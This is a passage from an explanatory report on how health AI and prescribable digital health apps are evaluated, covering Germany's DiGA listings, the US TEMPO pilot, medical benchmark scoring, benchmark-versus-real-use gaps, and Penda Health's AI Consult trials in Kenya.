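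Legal risk also limits how far companies can rely on the wellness label. Braidwood worried about liability, and Illinois has banned the use of AI tools for therapy. Employers and health plans can ask for trials even when regulators don't.

The incentive to avoid medical claims is probably stronger for companies that make general-purpose assistants. Pear had nothing to sell without a medical claim, whereas these companies can sell subscriptions for writing, coding and many other things. People will ask their assistants about insomnia and depression anyway, so claiming to treat either would bring few extra users and a lot of extra obligations. But the largest of these companies have far more money than Pear ever did, so it is harder for them to argue that they can't afford a trial.

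## Letting products in first and asking for proof later

Makers of prescription digital therapeutics usually had to pay for trials first and then wait for insurers to cover their products, and several ran out of money while they waited. Under conditional access, a product reaches patients on preliminary evidence, and an insurer pays for it while the maker collects more data. If the maker can't prove a benefit by a deadline, the product loses its conditional access.

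Patients get useful products sooner this way, and a small company has some income while its trial is running. But patients will also use some products that don't work, and insurers will pay for them. Germany has run a scheme like this since 2020, and the United States began a smaller one in 2026.

### How an app gets onto Germany's list

Germany's prescribable health apps are called DiGA, short for *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications). A 2019 law made them part of public health insurance, so their makers never faced the missing benefit category that held up similar products in Medicare. Public insurers must pay for any app on the official list. The insurers' national association describes the procedure in its yearly report to parliament (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026).

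The maker applies to BfArM, the federal institute for drugs and medical devices. According to BIOPRO's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung (DiGAV)* (2026), a summary of the rules, the app must already be a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that it meets European safety rules. BfArM then has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of a "positive care effect". The effect can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in how patients get their care, which is closer to a process measure.

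Makers that can already prove that their app has a benefit can get a permanent listing straight away. Others can apply for a provisional listing with a plan for evaluating the app, and then have 12 months to deliver the proof, or 24 at most. This route is open only to lower-risk apps, so makers of apps in the higher risk class, IIb, must prove a benefit first.

Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe a provisionally listed app like any other, and patients with the right diagnosis can ask their insurer for it directly. The maker sets the price for the first year, and a price negotiated with GKV-Spitzenverband applies from the 13th month. But the two sides can't negotiate until the trial is over. If the trial takes longer than a year, insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim the difference back afterwards. If the proof doesn't arrive in time, BfArM is supposed to take the app off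 the list.

Germany's health ministry, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit (2025), counted more than 200 makers that had applied to get in since May 2020.

### What happened to the first 74 apps

| Route and status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, now permanent | 34 |
| Provisional, still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional at first, since removed | 16 |
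| Total ever listed | 74 |

These counts come from GKV-Spitzenverband. Of the 60 apps that entered provisionally, 50 had a final result by the end of 2025. BfArM made 34 of them permanent (68%) and removed the other 16. About one in five of the 34 became permanent only with a narrower scope than they started with.

Removing a third of the apps shows that the scheme enforces its standards to some extent. But insurers also paid for roughly one app that didn't prove itself for every two that did.

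GKV-Spitzenverband writes that the makers of the 16 apps could not prove a benefit. A maker might have failed because a trial showed that its app doesn't work, or because it recruited too few patients or ran out of money. A new regulation requires BfArM to publish its reasons for each removal, which should make these cases easier to tell apart.

German patients have taken up apps far faster than Americans on Medicare. By the end of 2025, they had activated apps about 1.6 million times, and insurers had spent around €400 million on them. About 690,000 of those activations and more than €170 million of the spending came in 2025. Medicare's new codes for mental health apps had reached only a few hundred patients by September 2025. The two schemes differ in age and scope, but the gap suggests that guaranteed payment greatly increases use.

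A single app, Oviva's obesity program, accounts for much of the growth. Oviva reports in its *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026) that patients redeemed 306,700 activation codes for the program in 2025, more than double the number the year before and about 44% of the total for all apps. Oviva sees this as a sign of unmet need. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes the high sales of certain apps largely to marketing and to "prescription services", through which makers help patients get a prescription. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows how well the program works.

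### The argument over prices and trials

In an app's first year, makers have charged between €119 and €2,077.40. Their average price rose from €411 in the scheme's first year to €544 in 2025. The average negotiated price, for the 40 apps that have one, is €227 for three months. The two averages may cover different apps, but a gap this wide suggests that many makers start well above what insurers would agree to.

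According to GKV-Spitzenverband, insurers have advanced €63 million to makers through prices that were later reduced. They paid another €56 million above the negotiated prices during apps' first years and have no right to recover it. The association calls this business support at the expense of people who pay for health insurance. It wants to end provisional listing and have negotiated prices apply from the first day.

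The €56 million can also be seen as public money for research. Spread over 74 apps, it comes to about €760,000 each, which is not obviously too much for a randomized trial. The problem is that insurers pay makers according to price and sales, regardless of how good their trials are.

Makers dispute that the rules are lenient. The medical technology association BVMed points out in its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026) that even a provisional listing requires plausible early data, and argues that looking at costs alone is inadequate. In vfa's *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung* (2025), several industry associations complain that growing demands for evidence are slowing innovation. SVDGV (2025), which represents makers of digital health products, objected that the insurers' previous report ignored nearly a million people who had benefited from the apps. But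 that number is only a rough guide to use, because someone who activates an app may give up after a week.

The evidence is also in dispute. In FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* (2025; "high prices despite inadequately proven effectiveness"), researchers doubted that the trial results would hold for patients in general. But Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) write in SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* that the makers of all permanently listed apps submitted randomized trials.

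If so, Germany has obtained more trials from manufacturers than the FDA has. Amyx and colleagues found a pivotal randomized trial for fewer than half of the digital therapeutics in their American sample, though most of those products included hardware. A randomized trial can still have a weak comparison group, such as a waitlist, so the Bavarian researchers could be right about the quality of the evidence even if every manufacturer ran a randomized trial.

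### Measuring results in ordinary use

Germany now also monitors apps after they have earned a permanent listing. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), a regulation from January, requires makers of these apps to report how many minutes a week patients use them, how often, and how many patients drop out. The first reports are due by April 15, 2027. BfArM will publish the main results for an app once its maker has reported on at least 200 users in a quarter.

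In a course of 90 days or more, a patient who goes three weeks without using the app counts as a drop-out, even if they come back later. Makers must include drop-outs when they calculate average use, so they can't raise the average by counting only patients who kept using the app.

From April 2028, makers will also have to report how satisfied patients are and how they rate their own health. In one survey, patients rate their health only once, in the last week of the course, so it can't show whether anyone got better. In a second, they fill in a questionnaire specific to their illness at the start and again at the end. Neither survey has a comparison group, and patients can decline to answer. A maker that earned its listing only by improving how patients get care doesn't have to report on their health.

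Since January 1, 2026, a related law has required price agreements to tie part of the price to results, although BfArM won't receive the first data until 2027. Insurers and makers disagree on most issues, but their associations, GKV-Spitzenverband and SVDGV, jointly opposed both measures as bureaucracy in a letter to the health minister, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V* (2025). GKV-Spitzenverband has since added that nobody will learn anything from the new data.

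That complaint is fair for the health ratings, which can't separate an app's effect from ordinary recovery, but it is less convincing for drop-out rates. About half of reSET's patients didn't finish the core lessons, and a doctor choosing between two apps would want to know that figure for each. Makers who say that critics look only at costs should also welcome the chance to publish other data.

### TEMPO, the American pilot

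The American scheme has two parts, run by different agencies. Under TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules against selected makers, so they can offer a device before it is authorized. Under ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), Medicare pays for the care in which patients use the device.

ACCESS started in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years. It pays for patients' results rather than for each service, and organizations that join get recurring payments for managing a patient's condition (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). ACCESS covers early and established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the additions will include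 chronic lung disease, quitting tobacco, and substance use disorder, the condition reSET treats.

According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, a maker can join only if it is based in the United States and its device does not pose a potential for serious risk. Patients must use the device under a clinician's supervision and only within ACCESS. The FDA expects to select up to about ten makers in each of the four areas. It may waive premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices, and makers can also ask it to waive its requirements for informed consent and review by an ethics board. An organization must still obtain "enhanced consent" from patients before it uses a TEMPO device, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2* by the law firm Manatt.

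To join the pilot, a maker needs data showing that its device is adequately safe and a "reasonable expectation" that it could help. *Staying on TEMPO*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence this takes, or of what quality. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for these uses.

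The pilot's legal basis is also uncertain. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the FDA can legally let some devices onto the market without authorization while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot. The FDA had already ended its precertification pilot because it lacked the necessary legal powers.

### The first four companies

The FDA (2026) named the first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, on July 22. Dexcom will offer a program that combines sensor data with advice and "AI insights". The program is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, though a much better established one than EndeavorRx's attention test.

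Three more companies had joined the FDA's pilot by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Two of them, Cadence and Limbic, use generative AI. As of September, the FDA had not authorized any device with generative AI, MedTech Dive reported, and was asking whether to accept more uncertainty about such devices before they reach the market. Some Medicare patients may therefore use these devices before the agency has decided how to judge them.

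Cadence's software helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs within limits set in advance. Before Cadence joined, a retrospective analysis of more than 23,000 people found that their blood pressure had fallen by an average of 7/5 mm Hg after 30 weeks, MedTech Dive reports. That is a sizable fall, but it is a before-and-after figure, so it doesn't show how much the software added.

Limbic's service, Unpacked, is the closest of the four to an AI therapist. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes a voice agent that phones patients with depression or anxiety for scheduled 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. Patients can take the calls on a landline. Clinicians review the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company had sent the FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including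 nine peer-reviewed studies. He also said ACCESS pays fairly little, which favors companies that can treat more patients per clinician. This may widen access to therapy, but it also gives companies a reason to minimize clinicians' involvement.

SonderMind will offer a phone app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are already in therapy or on medication. MedTech Dive reports that people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use it. This caution seems sensible, given that self-harm rose in the trial of online skills training.

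All four companies must collect and report data on how their devices perform for their intended uses. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan for patient outcomes and a timetable for seeking authorization. It also suggests interim reports on harms, new risks and progress, for example every six months.

### Testing both schemes

Letting products in before they are proven is reasonable if somebody can recognize a failure and act on it. A scheme therefore needs a comparison group planned from the start, a deadline, a body that can remove the product, and a rule that payment stops if the product fails.

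Germany handles comparison groups well, if the makers' association is right about the randomized trials. Makers must submit an evaluation plan before patients get the app, so they can't choose a comparison that favors their app after seeing the results. The FDA's public description of TEMPO doesn't mention a comparison group. A performance goal, such as a certain fall in depression scores, is a much weaker test than a comparison group. In Rejoyn's trial, scores fell by 7.25 points with the sham app, so an ineffective product could have met a goal of seven points.

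Medicare's payments have the same weakness. If ACCESS rewards improvement, it will also reward a company whose patients would have got better anyway. According to FDA slides on the pilot, CMS will publish organizations' results after adjusting for differences in their patients' risk, which will help in comparing them. But CMS can only adjust for recorded differences. A better solution would be to randomly choose which eligible patients get a TEMPO device first and compare them with those still waiting. This would have the usual problems of a waitlist, but it would be far better than having no comparison group.

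Deadlines are hard to enforce. Germany limits the trial period to 24 months, but several apps have stayed in it longer, some because of lawsuits, and insurers kept paying the maker's price in the meantime. TEMPO has no common deadline. The FDA expects makers to seek authorization eventually and will discuss a timetable with each of them, but a company earning money from ACCESS may not hurry to apply.

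BfArM has removed apps from its list, although a few later returned. The FDA could presumably withdraw its permission from a TEMPO device, but it hasn't announced what result would lead it to do so. Withdrawal would also be awkward once thousands of patients relied on the device and Medicare was paying for their care.

Payment is the weakest part of Germany's system. If an app fails after a year, its maker keeps everything it earned, because insurers can't reclaim first-year payments. They can reclaim later payments, but some makers have become insolvent and never repaid them. Insurers have also sometimes had to pay the maker's chosen price again for apps that BfArM had removed and relisted. A simple fix would be to pay a modest fixed price during the trial and a higher one only if the app succeeds. ACCESS is better designed in this respect, because its low rates limit what Medicare can lose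 and a company earns less if its patients don't improve.

Both schemes are also easier to run for a product that changes little during its trial. The German rules treat a change that substantially affects the evidence of benefit as significant, which works for a set of fixed lessons. But a company like Limbic might want to replace its language model halfway through the study, and the FDA would then have to decide whether the earlier results still counted.

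Conditional access works because the maker wants something that the authorities can take away. The maker of a DiGA loses its insurance payments if the product fails, and a TEMPO company loses permission to offer its device. The maker of a general-purpose assistant sold without medical claims needs neither, so the authorities have no listing to cancel if the assistant doesn't help people with depression. A hospital or employer that buys an assistant has more leverage. It can sign a one-year contract, introduce the tool in some departments before others, and make renewal depend on how their results compare.

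## What medical benchmarks measure and what is lost when people use the model

Comparing departments in this way takes months. A benchmark score can be ready on the day a company releases a model, so it is often the first evidence a buyer sees. Older medical benchmarks are collections of exam questions. In many newer ones, the model replies to a patient or a clinician, and a grader marks the reply against a checklist.

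### Exam questions

MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A question might describe a woman whose calf has swollen after a long flight and ask which of four tests a doctor should order first. The model picks one, a program checks it against the answer key, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

This is a reasonable way to measure medical knowledge, but the person who wrote the question has already done much of the doctor's work. The writer included the flight, which the woman might not have thought relevant, left out everything else she would have talked about, and made sure that one of the four answers was correct. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but only 28% on cases from real health records. Newer models would probably do better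 on both.

### How HealthBench scores a conversation

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on something closer to a real exchange. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply in each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

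Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe mistakes. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from their own medical assistant, DR. INFO. A user wrote that a patient with hemophilia had a joint bleed that wouldn't stop, and that the patient's blood pressure was falling despite treatment with clotting factor. DR. INFO recommended fluids and more clotting factor but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help.

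| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | | −3 |

The score is −3 divided by 25, or −0.12. If DR. INFO had also given the dose, its total would have been 5 points and its score 0.20, even though it still didn't tell anyone to call for help. Good advice can partly make up for a dangerous omission in the score. An average score alone doesn't show whether a model made many small mistakes or a few that could kill someone.

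The method of averaging can also change a HealthBench score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise every negative score to zero before they average. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* describes the version that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, which keeps negative scores and adjusts only the final average. For two conversations scoring 0.8 and −0.4, the first method gives 0.4 and the second gives 0.2. In their evaluation, Ravichandran and colleagues gave DR. INFO 0.68 on HealthBench's hardest conversations, compared with a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 score came from the second method, some of DR. INFO's lead may come from the difference in averaging.

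The judge also makes mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the judgments of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, with 6,200 physicians' grades and found agreement of about 0.71 on macro-F1, a scale on which 1 is perfect. Physicians don't always agree with each other either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that about 82% of the variation in their grades was not explained by which physician was grading or which criterion they were applying. No physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

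Physicians who answered the HealthBench conversations without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, while OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.49. This gap doesn't measure medical skill alone, because about 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and a doctor typing a short reply will probably leave out many things that a model includes.

### Where models stood in November 2026

The best recent comparison is *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026). The collaboration shortlisted eight of 388 medical benchmarks and ran the same eight models on each. It dropped a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or if the scores were too close to tell the models apart. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge for the first reason and HealthBench for the second.

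They then tested 22 models on four of the remaining benchmarks and one of their own. The table also includes Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which combines tests of medical knowledge with more general ones.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| XLingHealth, NEJMQA-Exams and PubHealthBench | Answers questions on medical and health knowledge | Top three models all at 85 or above |
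| HealthBench Professional and InclusionMed-DxFiles | Answers clinicians' queries and diagnoses difficult published cases | GPT-6 Astra, 58.7 on average |
| PhysicianBench | Carries out a doctor's instructions in a health-record system | Claude Fable 5.1, 62% of cases |
| CHI-Bench | Handles insurance requests and care management | Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, 25.3% of cases |
| InclusionMed Index | Average of five benchmarks, including the four in the three rows above | Gemini 4 Argon, 49.1 |
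| Healthcare & Medical Index | Mix of medical and general tasks | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The PhysicianBench result is the best score among the ten models that ranked highest overall. Scores can't be compared across rows because the scoring rules differ. In PhysicianBench, for example, a model gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint, so a correct diagnosis can't make up for a wrong order.

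On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten highest-ranked models did worst at gathering information and asking for clarification. Psychiatry, the field that many prescription digital therapeutics belong to, had the lowest median score of the six specialties the researchers compared.

None of the five benchmarks was designed mainly to test how well models help patients or the public. Clinicians can use the results to narrow a list of models, but the results provide little evidence about what happens when a worried person at home types a question.

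### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap to run. On average, one InclusionMed task cost about 6 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, excluding grading. Researchers can also give the same cases to last year's model and this year's, which is hard to do with patients.

Benchmarks can also test rare emergencies without putting anyone at risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026. Researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions, such as with a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 52% of emergencies, it recommended an evaluation within a day or two instead of a trip to the emergency department. These included cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening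 complication of diabetes. To learn this from a trial, investigators would have had to wait for such patients and let the tool give them the wrong advice.

The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) explains that it rests on only four of the 60 cases. When researchers gave those four cases to six leading models, the models underestimated the emergency 16.7% to 50% of the time, depending on the question format. Other researchers could check the original result this quickly only because the cases were fixed and public.

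Testing on stored data can also rule out a use before patients depend on it. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid. Three physicians had reviewed each message, and 165 messages (8.2%) described a hazard. To work without a physician, a tool had to catch at least 80% of the hazards and clear at least 80% of the other messages. None of the tools, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, met both thresholds, alone or in combination. The single tool with the best balance between the two measures reached about 59% on each.

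One arrangement in which a clinician checked the flagged messages caught 94% of the hazards. But it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so the clinician would still have had to read most of them. A clinic could find this out without sending any automated replies.

A bad benchmark result is often more informative than a good one. A model that fails on clearly written cases is unlikely to do better when patients describe their symptoms badly, but one that passes may still fail with real users.

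### What happened when the public used the models

The clearest evidence of this gap comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), a randomized study led by the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine. The researchers recruited 1,298 members of the public and worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain (Reuters, 2026).

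Each participant read a scenario and had to decide whether to seek care and what kind, and name conditions that could explain the symptoms. Some participants used one of three language models, which *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) lists as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. Others had no model and used methods such as an internet search.

When the investigators gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than people without a model, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

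The gap was smaller for the choice of care. The models alone chose correctly in 56% of cases, and people using them did so in 44%, again no better than people without a model. This choice arguably matters more than the diagnosis, because someone who goes to the hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the illness. Even people who followed the models perfectly would often have made the wrong decision, which the 95% for diagnosis doesn't show.

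The participants were not ill, so the 34% is not a reliable estimate of how often real patients would get it right. A person with real stomach pain can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because everyone worked from a scenario. But the study measured only the decisions people made about these scenarios, and trials in clinics would be needed to find out whether patients recover.

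The University of Oxford's (2026) statement on the study included the comment that AI isn't ready to take on the role of the physician. That comment goes further than the results, which show that the three models tested didn't help people with ten specific problems.

### Where the 61 points went

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the study to find where the models' advantage disappeared. It starts with the benchmark result and makes the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

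| Conditions | Correct condition identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete question and the model decides | 95% | |
| Members of the public write the question | 83% | 12 |
| The exchange takes several turns | 64% | 19 |
| The person decides | 34% | 30 |

The first 12 points were lost because ordinary people describe a problem differently from doctors. They may leave out a symptom or make it sound minor. Another 19 points were lost when the question became a conversation, in which the important facts may be spread over several messages. The last 30 were the difference between what the model could identify and what the person finally answered.

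Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the question and how many turns it takes. Researchers can test them by comparing the benchmark with real conversations. If the two differ, researchers can build a better one, with questions from patients and exchanges of several turns. In this study, task assumptions accounted for 31 of the 61 points.

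Outcome assumptions, which accounted for the other 30 points, concern what happens outside the conversation. Counting the model's answer as the final decision assumes that people will follow it. Using a convenient measure, such as a health worker's opinion of the advice, assumes that it reflects whether patients get better care. More realistic conversations can't test either assumption, because the evidence is in what people do afterwards.

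The paper writes each assumption's contribution as Γ, and the contributions add up to the whole gap, here 12 + 19 + 30 = 61. Raman and colleagues warn that this breakdown is approximate. If they had introduced the several-turn conversation before the public's wording, the 12 and the 19 could have been different, though they would still have added up to 31. The figures also come from a single study and may not apply to other models or patients. Some assumptions don't clearly belong to either group.

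The 30 lost points are not necessarily the users' fault. If a model mentions the right condition in the middle of a long list, many people will miss it. A company might recover some of the points by making its model's replies shorter and clearer, but it would have to test the new replies on people to find out.

Less may be lost in some other kinds of work. A programmer can run the code an assistant writes and see whether it works, so a coding benchmark can come fairly close to real use. Raman and colleagues expect law and finance to be more like medicine, because results in those fields depend on what people do with the advice.

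### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already old when the study came out in 2026. Newer models answer medical questions more accurately, and they may also be better at drawing out facts that people forget to mention. If so, much of the 31-point loss in the conversation could disappear.

The objection is reasonable, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

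In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how three more recent models respond at the start of a conversation. They gave four cases to an OpenAI chat model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each case began with a short, vague message. In one, the patient wrote that they were throwing up and suspected food poisoning. The patient only later mentioned diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and strange breathing, which suggest ketoacidosis.

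In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting patient. They did much better when the patient's first message was about chest pain, which sounds dangerous.

Hua and colleagues then told the models to ask a few important questions before giving any advice. With this instruction, all 12 conversations began with at least three questions relevant to urgency, and none began with home-care advice. So some of the problem is easy to fix, but even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication straight away. The test was very small, with one run of each case under each condition, and it didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

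*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries in the Global South. The share that researchers rated high-risk rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The increase makes it harder to assume that each upgrade is safer. It doesn't prove that the newer models gave worse advice, because users weren't randomly assigned to models and people may bring more serious problems to a model they trust more.

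Raman and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that better models will still need testing in conditions close to real use because a higher benchmark score can't show what patients will do. They are right, but their argument doesn't establish how large the gap is today. The 61-point figure is for models from 2024, and a new study could find a much smaller gap.

### Simulated patients

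A cheaper way to make a benchmark more realistic is to have another language model play the patient. Researchers give this model a case and tell it how to behave. For one set of conversations, Gourabathina and colleagues told the simulated patient to use everyday language, answer only the question asked and add no new symptoms. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations to see whether an assistant asks about the right things.

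In *MedPI* (2026), researchers tested models on simulated patients that became confused by medical jargon and held back information from an assistant they didn't trust. GPT-5 did better than most other models but fell well short of what the researchers thought safe use would require. Most models had trouble working out which illnesses could explain the symptoms, and many overlooked reasons not to give a drug.

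*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares models that simulate patients with the human actors who play patients in medical training. The models reproduced the medical content quite well, but their conversational style differed from the actors' and they tended to express more negative emotion. The researchers relied on automatic measures and didn't ask clinicians or students whether the simulated patients seemed realistic.

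The most detailed comparison with ordinary users comes from a study outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start than people did and objected less when something went wrong. Those asked to rate the assistant also often gave it higher marks than people did.

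If simulated patients behave the same way, they will make assistants look better than they are. When a patient mentions the skipped insulin in the first message, the assistant doesn't have to ask about it. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking simulated patients against real conversations, such as the 1,800 that Bean and colleagues collected. They could then use the simulated patients to study the 31 points lost in the conversation. For the other 30, they would still need to find out whether real people go to the hospital when an assistant tells them to.

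## What trials of AI assistants with patients have found

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested an AI assistant called AI Consult in three increasingly demanding ways. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what clinicians type into the electronic medical record and provide feedback. The clinician still makes every decision. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has completed three years of medical education and a supervised internship.

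### A review of 1,469 records

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice, which they did in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They judged the advice to be in line with local guidelines in 99% of cases and found false or invented content in 3.4%. In one case, GPT-4o took "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

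They also found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug, and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. Clinicians had at least partly followed the harmful advice in 67 of the 115. In another 118 records (8.0%), the advice helped clinicians remove or reduce a risk in their own first notes.

These similar numbers don't show that the tool did as much harm as good, because the risks differed in severity and follow-up reviews found no patient hurt by the harmful advice. But the review had no comparison group, so it could show what kinds of mistakes GPT-4o made and how often clinicians caught them, but not whether patients were better off.

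### A study of 40,000 visits

Clinicians had ignored a lot of good advice, so Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one meant advice the clinician could choose to read. A red warning stayed on the screen until the clinician acknowledged it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic.

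*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. In the study, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

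This is much better evidence than the review, but the physicians judged only what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so a clinician could get a higher rating by recording more, without examining patients any better. OpenAI also funded the study, employed several of the authors and selected the physicians.

Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Researchers who rely on a language model to judge results may therefore overestimate how much another model helps.

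The benefit also depended on how clinicians used the software. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red warnings unresolved as clinicians without it would have. After Penda coached them and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues, they acted on more of the warnings.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients.

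### The randomized trial

A formal trial began on April 22, 2025, four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because clinicians would remember what they had learned from the tool when they saw their next patient. Patients didn't know which group their clinician was in.

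The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost contact with only 90. Two Kenyan family physicians independently reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the clinician was in.

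The clinicians' records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses, 1.71 for treatment plans and 1.68 for the notes overall.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the tool, so the adjusted result suggests a benefit, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

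This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose clinic A sees sicker patients than clinic B, and most patients in the tool group go to clinic A:

| Invented example | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

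The tool does better at each clinic but looks worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic where failure was more common.

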